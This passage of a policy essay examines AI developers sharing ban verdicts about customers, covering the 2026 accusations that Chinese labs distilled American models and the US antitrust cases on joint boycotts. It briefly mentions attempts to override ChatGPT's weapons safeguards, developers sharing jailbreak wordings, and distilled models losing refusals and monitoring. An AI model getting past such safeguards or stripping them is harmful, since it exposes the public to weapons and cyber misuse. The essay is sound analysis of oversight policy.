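The same arithmetic makes a strong case for sharing. Suppose an abuser has accounts with all three developers, and each has a 60% chance of catching him. Without sharing, he loses every account only if all three catch him, which happens about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so he keeps at least one account 78% of the time. If the developers share every verdict and always act on it, he keeps his accounts only if all three miss him, which happens about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

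Sharing techniques can't easily stop as many abusers as fully sharing names. If better techniques raised each developer's chance of catching an abuser to 80%, he would still keep an account somewhere 49% of the time. Each developer would have to catch almost 98% of abusers to match full sharing.

However, a company that protects legitimate users by ignoring nearly all the verdicts it receives also loses nearly all the benefit of sharing, so the value of sharing depends mainly on whether its reviewers can tell correct verdicts from mistaken ones.

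| What recipients do with a verdict | Abuser keeps at least one account | Legitimate users shut out everywhere, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Receive none, because nobody shares | 78% | 0.001 |
| Adopt all of them | 6% | 3,000 |
| Adopt half, right or wrong | 39% | 750 |
| Adopt 5%, right or wrong | 74% | 7.5 |
| Adopt 90% of correct verdicts and 5% of mistaken ones | 12% | 7.5 |

The last row is the best target because it gives up a small part of the benefit of full sharing and avoids almost all of the harm. Recipients can achieve it only if they receive evidence along with the verdict. It is unknown whether any review team could uphold 90% of correct verdicts and only 5% of mistaken ones. Those rates seem plausible for fraud but optimistic for questions about viruses.

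Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how many abusers there are. Suppose there are 1,000 for every million legitimate users. Adopting every verdict then shuts out an additional 720 abusers and about 3,000 legitimate users, or roughly four legitimate users per abuser. With the careful review in the last row, it shuts out an additional 660 or so abusers and seven or eight legitimate users. One could defend even the first trade if each abuser might cause a pandemic, but it would be absurd as a way to stop spammers.

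The 78% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing because it assumes that the developers' chances of catching an abuser are independent. If 60% of abusers were careless enough for every developer to catch and the other 40% were skilled enough to fool them all, each developer would still catch 60%, but the rest would keep their accounts with or without sharing. Sharing helps when the developers see different evidence, as they did with the network of fake dating apps.

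### Abusers who go elsewhere

Some banned abusers come back under another identity. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns investors that customers may return through replacement accounts. If half of all abusers can do this without leaving anything for another developer to match, 42% of abusers would still have an account under full sharing, instead of 6%. This would help few of the 3,000 wrongly banned users, since most of them wouldn't forge a new identity.

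Others go to a developer outside the arrangement. Suppose Developer D is outside it and is as careful as the rest, catching 60% of abusers and wrongly banning 0.1% of legitimate users. Even if A, B and C adopt each other's verdicts automatically, D will accept all but about three of the 3,000 people they wrongly shut out. D's presence also raises an abuser's chance of keeping an account somewhere from 6% to 44%. That is a real drawback, but the chance would be 87% if none of the four developers shared verdicts.

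So a competent developer outside the arrangement almost completely protects legitimate users from losing access everywhere, while undoing only part of the arrangement's benefit against abuse. This is an argument for not recruiting every good developer, since recruiting the last one would raise the number of people shut out from three per million to at least 3,000 per million.

The argument is weaker when the outsider is careless. If D catches only 10% of abusers, abusers keep an account 91% of the time, and they will look for D, as the Zhipu staff did when they moved to models with weaker safeguards. Open-weight models are the extreme case. Sharing may still help if the outside models are worse or take more effort to use, but its advocates should count as a benefit only the abusers who give up or settle for a weaker tool, not everyone who loses an account.

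### Whether the people shut out have a fair complaint

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises Creel and Hellman's view in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" as being that systemic exclusion at scale is unfair to the people excluded even when overall accuracy is high. They therefore reject the kind of argument that would defend sharing because it excludes only 750 people per million, or because each developer in the example treats 99.9% of its legitimate users correctly. Those figures don't justify the virologist in particular losing every supplier.

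*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* discusses later work in which Creel bases the complaint on contractualism, the theory that a system is wrong if the people who live under it could reasonably reject it. On this view, people shut out everywhere have a fair objection if a feasible alternative that imposes little burden would reduce the exclusion rather than shift it to other people.

Independent review cuts the number of legitimate users shut out from 750 to 7.5, and no one else is shut out instead. The amount of work it takes depends on how many verdicts the developers share. If Anthropic had passed on every ban in the first half of 2026, each recipient would have had about 63,000 verdicts a day to check, and would certainly have let software accept them. A small team could properly read the roughly 63 a day that each recipient would have had if Anthropic had passed on only the most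 serious one in a thousand.

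## Sharing information about rivals: the distillation cases

The cartel charge is strongest when the banned customer is a competitor, because the developer and the others it warns may profit from the ban whether or not it is justified. The estimates so far don't account for this, since they treat a wrongful ban as an accident the developer would rather have avoided. The main example involves distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American developers have been warning each other about Chinese companies they believe are copying their models in this way.

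### How distillation works and who may do it

In distillation, engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They needed o1 to answer each question only once and could reuse its answers as often as they liked.

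Distillation doesn't make the student model a complete copy of the teacher. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that stealing a model means getting the file of numbers that makes it up, which distillation can't provide. Distillation can only speed up or replace some stages of training. Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

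Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its larger Gemini models into the fast, cheap Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and according to Toner most people in the field accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. The companies make roughly the same distinction by banning the development of competing models, although OpenAI's ban has some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission.

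Whether distillation is permitted depends largely on whether the distiller competes with the model's owner. This sets it apart from the other kinds of misuse that developers warn each other about. Helping someone build a biological weapon would be wrong whatever the terms of service said, but much of what is wrong with distillation is that it breaks a contract the model's owner wrote. Breaking a contract can still be wrong, and opening thousands of accounts under false names to do it is worse. But distillation itself is not illegal, as AsiaOne notes.

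### The accusations and the replies

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. The memo accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that the memo mentioned possible attempts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

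Anthropic followed on 23 February with much more detail. It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the West, accounted for only about 1% of the total. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

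Anthropic said that it had "high confidence" in these attributions and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. By February it was also sharing technical indicators about these rivals with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

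In April, Bloomberg reported, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing such information through the Forum. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment, according to the fuller version of the report in The Star, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that Chinese state media took the story as a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

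The argument became more specific in July, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). This time Moonshot's staff responded. Randy Xia, a team member, pointed out that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, said K3's improvement came from an original design. Outside researchers also complained of a lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

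Xia's reply is a good argument against the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers, because a developer can add new training data late in the process. A developer can also start collecting answers from a new model quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

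In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names the three companies that Anthropic had named, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu). It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

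The advisory carries official weight, but it contains errors. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling other companies' models "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Its list of distilled models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later, so the agencies may only have got the period wrong. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model for anyone to download, under a licence that allows people to build on it. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, which Anthropic's figures support.

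China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It also accused Washington of suppressing competition and threatened countermeasures (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting against anything that amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

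The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and the American agencies agree, but this doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The charge of double standards is only partly convincing. Many Chinese developers publish their models for others to use, and an American company has permission to distil those that are openly licensed. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't publish theirs.

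It is unclear how much the copying helped. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale only shows that the Chinese companies wanted the answers, not how much of a model's ability came from them. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers were keeping up, and two people familiar with those developers later told Reuters much the same. But a US official told Reuters that the US government thinks it is the main reason. The agencies may have secret evidence.

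### The security argument and the commercial one

The security argument is that distillation can copy an American model's skills without the protections its developer built around it. The student may not learn to refuse dangerous requests, and it doesn't acquire the separate software that monitors the teacher's conversations. If the student's maker publishes it, anyone can use those skills without being monitored. Foreign governments can also put them to military use. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation, the Forum's term for distillation without the developer's authorisation.

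There is evidence for the military part. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. The safeguards part rests more on prediction. Anthropic says distilled models are "unlikely" to keep the original's protections, which sounds plausible, but it reports no test of the three companies' models. Those companies could also add their own safeguards. A model built without distillation can be just as unsafe, so safety depends on how the finished model behaves.

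The commercial argument is that a company that spends heavily on research and then loses customers to a cheap imitation has less reason to do the research. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. That figure comes from one anonymous person who had seen the findings, and nobody has published the method behind it. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how many users of the cheaper models would otherwise have paid the American price. It also leaves out what customers gain. If a business switches from a $100 service to a $20 one, the American developer loses the profit on a $100 sale, but the business saves $80.

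Officials and companies often make the two arguments together. In a White House memo, Kratsios warned that foreign copiers could offer seemingly comparable products at a fraction of the cost and could strip out security protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In their advisory, the security agencies warn of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which could be a commercial or a security concern. The skills they list as targets include customer service and creative writing, which have no obvious use as weapons.

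Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, may have stated the commercial worry most frankly. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that he publicly conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance, but still criticised the model because models that anyone can download reduce what frontier developers earn. One official's post isn't company policy, but a sceptic would expect a company in a cartel to object to a competitor's product even while accepting that copying didn't explain its quality, as Ball did.

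### Whether the motives can be separated

Outsiders can't tell from the companies' statements whether they are acting mainly to protect the public or their revenue, and the people inside may not be able to either. An employee who closes accounts used to copy the company's model does both at once. Mixed motives aren't damning in themselves, and nobody minds that a shop is also protecting its profits when it warns other shops about a gang of thieves. The concern is what the companies would do when the two goals conflict, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they do.

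| Case | What the safeguards argument recommends | What the commercial argument recommends | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company copies a model and releases it without safeguards | Warn the others | Warn the others if it takes customers | Every company named as a target of the sharing is Chinese |
| A small lab with few customers releases a dangerous copy | Warn the others | Ignore it | Anthropic first named three of China's leading labs |
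| A large rival copies a model but adds good safeguards | Little reason to warn anyone | Warn the others | Anthropic's account doesn't compare safeguards |
| A warning reveals a rival's plans | Keep the plans out of the warning | Use them | No company has published a record of use |

The first row is hard to interpret. If the members shared information only about foreign copiers, the reason could be fear of foreign armies, reluctance to upset American partners, or just the absence of American campaigns on this scale. American developers do sometimes cut each other off, as Anthropic did with OpenAI and xAI, but no published evidence connects those decisions to information sharing. If a developer caught an American start-up using thousands of false accounts and treated it exactly like MiniMax, that would count against the charge of national favouritism. It wouldn't rule out a commercial motive,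 since American rivals take customers too.

The size of the laboratories named is more informative about motive, because the most dangerous laboratories don't always earn the most revenue. A small laboratory that strips the safeguards from a model good at chemistry could do far more harm than a large company that trains a customer service bot. TechInformed notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models among the top 15 on a widely used leaderboard. They were the most threatening competitors, but also the ones best able to turn copied answers into a powerful model, so naming them is consistent with either a commercial or a safety motive. Warnings that included obscure laboratories would be better evidence of a safety purpose.

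The third row would be the best test, because the safeguards argument mostly fails if the copy refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original. An independent laboratory could ask both models the same hazardous questions and compare the answers. Even if the copy passed, the military argument would remain, but a developer that kept sending warnings about a careful rival's civilian products would have trouble describing those warnings as safety measures.

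Anyone who investigates a distillation campaign learns something about the competitor behind it. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could see which skills MiniMax wanted the model to have. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a set of accounts is fraudulent, OpenAI can look for those accounts. If it also tells OpenAI what MiniMax is working on, two competitors know a third one's plans. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. A log of what each company sent, which employees opened it and what they did next would let an auditor check whether companies were sharing or using information about a rival's plans. The auditor would have reason to ask, for example, why a product manager had read a file meant to help security staff close fraudulent accounts.

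### Whether this falls within the Forum's purpose

The Forum called the sharing "narrowly scoped" when it announced the agreement. The stated purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety, which don't include lost revenue.

The distillation campaigns fit the agreement's threats category fairly well, because a competitor that gets in through thousands of fraudulent accounts clearly has "unauthorized access". But the category describes how someone got in, while the agreement's stated purpose concerns the harm that might follow. A competitor that uses a false account to improve its model's creative writing can therefore fit the category even though the case has little to do with that purpose.

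The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation*, published the same day as Anthropic's account, argues entirely from safety. It warns that a student model trained on scientific reasoning might help with weapons, and one trained on coding might help with cyberattacks. It is reasonable to extend the original purpose of the Forum's information-sharing channel to those skills, but a stretch to extend it to customer service. Neither the Forum's progress update from a week earlier nor its current description of what members share mentions distillation, although distillation is the only use of the channel that a member has confirmed to the press in connection with named competitors.

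The brief also counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within a company or under a permissive licence. On that definition, a developer can make a competitor's conduct adversarial by changing its own licence, even if the danger is unchanged. A safety body that defines threats by its members' commercial terms lets those members widen its scope. The Forum could avoid this by asking members to name the dangerous capability at risk before they share information about a competitor.

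Each company already had a ban that excluded DeepSeek before the sharing began. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI also prohibits customers in China, so DeepSeek lost no account that it was entitled to hold. The warnings make those bans more effective. This is easier to defend than a boycott in which competitors agree to refuse a customer each would have served. It would be harder to defend if the companies had agreed on the regional bans together, but nothing published suggests that they did.

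### Effects on bystanders

Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too. The Forum concedes that people also use each of the methods in its brief for harmless reasons. A university team might, for example, train a small model on Claude's answers for a paper about language learning, with no plans to sell it. If Anthropic flagged the team and shared only the word "distillation", another developer couldn't tell the team from a commercial competitor.

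The best documented effects on bystanders come from checks on who customers are and where they live. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had begun requiring some customers to provide a government-issued ID and a photograph of themselves. Soon after the announcement, a founder of an AI application start-up in Beijing lost access to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, though he didn't know whether the new rule was the cause. Within days he was using OpenAI's Codex instead, because OpenAI had the same regional prohibition but didn't check IDs.

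His case suggests that the two companies weren't working from a common list, or at least that OpenAI hadn't acted on one. It is only one case, though, and OpenAI may never have heard of him. He had no part in the dispute over copying, but he was breaking both companies' rules against customers in China.

Founders of Chinese origin who live elsewhere have a stronger complaint if these checks catch them. Anthropic's published rule concerns location and corporate ownership, and a Chinese passport doesn't establish either. There is no documented case of Anthropic rejecting someone for nationality alone. But a hurried reviewer could easily rely on the passport instead of checking further, and a warning from another developer about "Chinese distillation" would make that more tempting. A company could guard against this by recording which fact led to each refusal.

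Employees of Chinese-owned firms abroad are excluded whatever they use Claude for. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which means more paperwork for many people with no connection to China. These measures all come from Anthropic's own policies, and no published case connects a bystander's exclusion to information that one developer received from another. This is mildly reassuring at most, because a customer who lost an account this way would probably never find out why.

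One of the agencies' recommendations could make mistakes even harder to discover. They advise developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the copied material is worth less. A customer who loses an account knows it and can appeal, but a customer wrongly flagged by the software would keep paying for worse answers without knowing. If developers also shared their suspicions, a wrongly suspected researcher who checked one model's answer against another's could get bad answers from both. A developer that adopts this advice should not alter a customer's answers solely because another company suspects that customer.

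Stopping distillation would also affect people whom no developer suspects of copying. The best models that the virologist could download and run herself are Chinese, and if distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, those models would fall further behind without it. The companies that might one day share her name with each other would also have weakened her main alternative.

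## Testing joint exclusion under competition law

When an AI developer warns others about a company that copies its models, it is asking its competitors to help keep another competitor out. American courts have ruled on similar conduct for more than a century under antitrust law, the American term for competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint ...". Almost any commercial agreement restrains trade a little, so courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. The government can enforce the ban, and anyone whose business or property suffers from a violation can sue for three times the loss.

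A lawyer advising the developers would first ask whether they have agreed to anything and what the agreement restrains. The lawyer would then ask whether a court would condemn the agreement outright or weigh its harms against its benefits, and finally whether a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The leading cases concern dresses, gas burners and telephone wires, so applying them to AI takes some judgment.

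### Whether there is an agreement

Section 1 covers only joint conduct, so it doesn't apply if Developer A bans the virologist on its own. A company may generally choose its customers. If Developer B then bans her too, the two bans alone don't prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than similar behaviour by telephone companies. The platforms that dropped Alex Jones within two days could have used the same defence.

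A refusal to deal can be collective because of a promise the firms made in advance, even if none of them had the victim in mind at the time. Harold Silver traded securities from Dallas and relied on private telephone wires to firms that belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered those firms to disconnect him and refused to tell him why. When they joined the Exchange, the firms had promised to obey its orders. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that this promise made the refusal collective, even though the firms had held no meeting about Silver. Their willingness to trade with him by other means did not excuse the refusal.

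On this reasoning, if the developers promise to refuse anyone another member bans, they have agreed to refuse the virologist before any of them has heard of her. They would still have a problem under competition law if they denied her only their best models.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have signed a contract, so there is an agreement among them. But its published terms are about sharing information, which courts distinguish from agreeing to refuse customers. The developers' best precedent may be *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement companies had told each other about contractors abusing a type of contract to get more cement at a fixed price than their jobs needed. The companies had also circulated lists of customers behind on their payments. The Supreme Court found this lawful because sellers could warn each other about fraud, and the government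 hadn't shown that they had agreed how to treat anyone on the lists.

Members could still lose this protection through their behaviour. If every member bans every reported customer within the hour, and the others complain when one doesn't, a jury may well infer an understanding between them. An audit that checks whether each member read the evidence supports their claim to decide independently, but one that checks whether each member banned the customer undermines it.

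### What the agreement restrains

The closest precedent for the distillation dispute is *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a group of dress manufacturers for jointly refusing to supply certain shops. In the 1930s, makers of fashionable women's dresses complained of "style piracy", their term for other manufacturers copying their designs and selling the copies for less. The designs had no copyright or patent protection, so 176 manufacturers acted through a guild and refused to supply shops that sold copies.

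The guild ran a shared blocklist on paper. It sent its members red cards naming uncooperative shops and white cards naming cooperative ones. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut them off. The guild sent shoppers to look for copies, audited its members' books and fined members who sold to shops on the red cards. Its trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy.

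The guild argued that it hadn't fixed prices, limited output or lowered quality. The Supreme Court answered that the law forbids other restraints too, and that the guild aimed to destroy one kind of competition. The argument that they don't fix prices would fail for AI developers too.

The AI developers have a better case than the dressmakers in one respect. The copyists in the dress case imitated dresses on open sale, while the companies accused of distillation allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts and broke a contract. That gives each developer a good reason to close the accounts, but it doesn't clearly entitle them to agree on a boycott. According to the court's published summary of the dress case, a combination of this kind would have been unlawful even if copying had been a civil wrong in every state.

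The guild targeted shops that sold copies, as well as the copyists. The AI equivalent would be for the leading developers to stop supplying any cloud provider or software company that also offered a Chinese model they considered a copy. Nothing published suggests that they have done this. If someone proposes it, the developers' lawyers should point to the red cards the guild used to identify shops its members would not supply.

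Developers can compete over which customers they accept as well as over price, and an agreement to refuse the virologist restrains this less obvious kind of competition. One developer might win business from biologists by examining their cases more carefully than its rivals do, but it can't if they have all agreed to refuse anyone whom one of them has flagged.

Exchanging information can also restrain competition even when nobody refuses a customer, because companies that know each other's plans have less reason to compete hard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes information sharing among the antitrust concerns that safety cooperation raises. Courts ask how recent and specific the information is, whether it is public, and how few sellers there are. The last factor counts against AI developers, since three companies take nearly all the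 spending in Menlo's figures, so what they share matters a great deal. A stolen card number reveals nothing about A's prices, but a list of A's largest customers, or an account of what a rival is training its next model to do, could easily affect how B competes.

### Condemned outright or weighed

Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. They treat nakedly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the competitive benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court (1998) said in *NYNEX v. Discon* that the per se rule exists because certain agreements so often do harm, and so rarely prove justified, that it isn't worth examining each one.

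The choice of rule often decides the case, because under the automatic rule developers might never get to present their evidence about weapons or fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, declined to hear much of the dressmakers' evidence that piracy was ruining them, and the Supreme Court approved.

For some decades the courts were quick to condemn boycotts in this way. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses and twice submitted it to the American Gas Association for testing, but didn't get the association's seal of approval. The company alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners without a seal. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. The company did not have to show that the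 public had suffered, and it didn't matter that its disappearance would barely affect the market. But the court decided only that the allegations, if true, described a violation. It didn't find that the tests were rigged or that the burner was safe.

The automatic rule has since narrowed. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops. In 1978 it expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, with no explanation or hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices, but lost its share of the cooperative's profits, which had come to about $10,000 that year. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically, because Pacific hadn't shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something Pacific needed to compete.

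The opinion also identified features generally shared by the boycotts that had been condemned automatically. The boycotters were trying to disadvantage a competitor, often by cutting it off from something it needed. They frequently dominated the market and generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market work better. A boycott need not have all these features to be condemned automatically. The following year, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Supreme Court warned against expanding the category indiscriminately.

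An agreement against a start-up could come very close to this description. Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf on its own. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to cut it off, they would have taken away the models that Windsurf's product needed while selling coding tools of their own. A court might well condemn such an agreement without further inquiry unless the companies had a convincing reason for it.

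Moonshot would have a harder case because it would have to argue that it needs its rivals' models to compete with them. The developers would reply that no company has a right to use a competitor's product as raw material. Anthropic and OpenAI had also each banned customers in China before the sharing began. An agreement to keep those bans in place would still be risky, since it would stop either company from lifting its ban.

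The virologist does not compete with any of the developers, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason even if they had expressly agreed to refuse her. Under this rule, as the Supreme Court set it out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), she would first have to prove substantial harm to competition. The developers would then offer a competitive justification, and she could answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

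She might easily fail at the first step, because losing one biologist as a customer barely affects the market for AI models. A court could think the developers had treated her very badly and still rule against her. She would also need to show damage to her business or property, which is hard for an academic whose main loss is time. Several thousand researchers excluded under the same policy would have a much better case. Antitrust law gives developers a strong reason to avoid joint refusals, but it is a poor way for an individual to challenge the loss of an account.

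### Whether safety is a defence

The developers' most natural defence is that they acted to protect the public. The engineers' professional society used this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its code of ethics stopped members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed structures that might kill people. The Supreme Court upheld a decision striking down the rule, as the *First Amendment Encyclopedia* recounts. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a court couldn't accept the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

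AI developers could run into the same problem. Suppose they argue that if they competed for biologists, one of them would accept a terrorist, so they agreed not to compete. This is the engineers' argument applied to a worse disaster. The size of the disaster ought to matter, and it is hard to imagine a judge awarding damages to someone who really was building a pathogen. But the engineers' case contains no clear exception for very large dangers, and the plaintiff is more likely to be someone like the virologist.

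Developers would be safer arguing that sharing makes competition work better. Fraud warnings let a small developer stay open to new customers without employing a large investigations team, and honest customers no longer pay for the losses. The court in the engineers' case accepted that professional rules can regulate competition without suppressing it. On this view, the developers should describe the benefit as better and cheaper detection by each company, and have evidence for it.

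### A less restrictive way

Developers can usually get most of what they want without agreeing to refuse anyone. One developer can send its evidence to another, which then decides for itself whether to refuse the user. In the illustrative figures for three developers, careful review stopped nearly as many abusers as automatic adoption and shut out far fewer legitimate users. A plaintiff could use that comparison to argue that an agreement to refuse users is unnecessary. The developers would then have to show that real reviewers would do much worse than the figures assume, or that stopping the few extra abusers justifies shutting out more legitimate users.

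Fair procedure is a weaker defence than it might appear, because the Stock Exchange could also point to a federal statute that made it responsible for policing its members. The Supreme Court accepted that this duty could justify some boycotts, but not one against a man who had repeatedly asked for the reasons and never received them. The justices thought that having to give reasons would discourage accusations that couldn't be supported, and that the accused person's answer would often weaken the case against him.

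No statute puts AI developers in charge of policing their customers. When Pacific Stationery argued that it should have had a hearing, the Supreme Court replied that the lawfulness of a joint exclusion doesn't depend on whether the procedure was fair. The dressmakers' boycott had already been held unlawful even though they ran tribunals. Notice and appeal are still worth having, because they catch mistakes and leave a record of why each company acted.

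### Four kinds of sharing

The table applies these rules to four things Developer A might do. The risk ratings are a judgment from the older cases.

| What the developers do | How a US court would probably see it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A shares a jailbreak, and B repairs its model | Technical cooperation that excludes nobody | Lowest |
| A shares an indicator, such as a card number linked to fraud | Lawful if B uses it to decide which accounts to examine; less certain if B's software rejects every match | Low to moderate |
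| A shares a verdict, and B reviews the case alone | Lawful if the review is real; evidence of an agreement if B always follows A | Moderate |
| A and B agree to refuse a named customer | A group boycott, perhaps illegal automatically if the customer is a competitor | Highest |

Sharing a jailbreak is safest because it helps each developer improve its own product and leaves it free to sell to anyone. The developers could still create legal risk by agreeing on how their models should respond. Each can choose its own repair after learning that a certain wording gets past its safeguards, but if they promise each other that no model will answer a whole class of virology questions, they have agreed to limit what they sell. A court would probably weigh that agreement under the rule of reason, and the developers might win, but they would need a justification that they wouldn't need for simply exchanging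 jailbreaks.

Even if B's software rejects every match to a shared indicator, that doesn't prove an agreement, because B may have chosen that setting alone. A and B have an agreement if they choose the setting together.

A shared verdict is harder to defend, because A is telling a competitor whom it has decided not to serve. B should be able to show why it reached its own conclusion, preferably in a note that refers to something other than A's ban. It helps if B sometimes disagrees with A. If B reports back, "We have banned her too", A learns that its competitor won't be gaining the customer, and the two can begin to rely on each other to refuse the same customers. Reporting mistakes back to A is useful and carries less of this risk. The members could publish their overall rate of disagreement without saying who banned whom.

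Agreeing to refuse a named customer carries the most legal risk and adds surprisingly little to sharing the evidence. If the evidence is as bad as developer A says, developer B will ban the customer after reading it. The agreement matters only when B would otherwise have kept the customer, because it disagreed with A or wanted the money. The usual purpose of a cartel is to stop competitors from making their own decisions, so a court will be suspicious of any agreement that does this.

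### Calling a rival a threat

A company can face a lawsuit for warning users about another company's product, even if it had no agreement with anyone. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and immediately began flagging Enigma's two most popular ones. Malwarebytes customers who tried to download them saw a security warning. Enigma said the new criteria were a pretext for taking its customers. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to frighten people into downloading them.

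Malwarebytes relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects companies from being sued for blocking material they consider objectionable. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this defence by two votes to one. It held that the law doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The dissenting judge pointed out that the statute contains no such exception. The court didn't decide what Malwarebytes's reasons were. Enigma sued for false advertising and brought claims under New York law, so the case doesn't show how antitrust law would treat the label.

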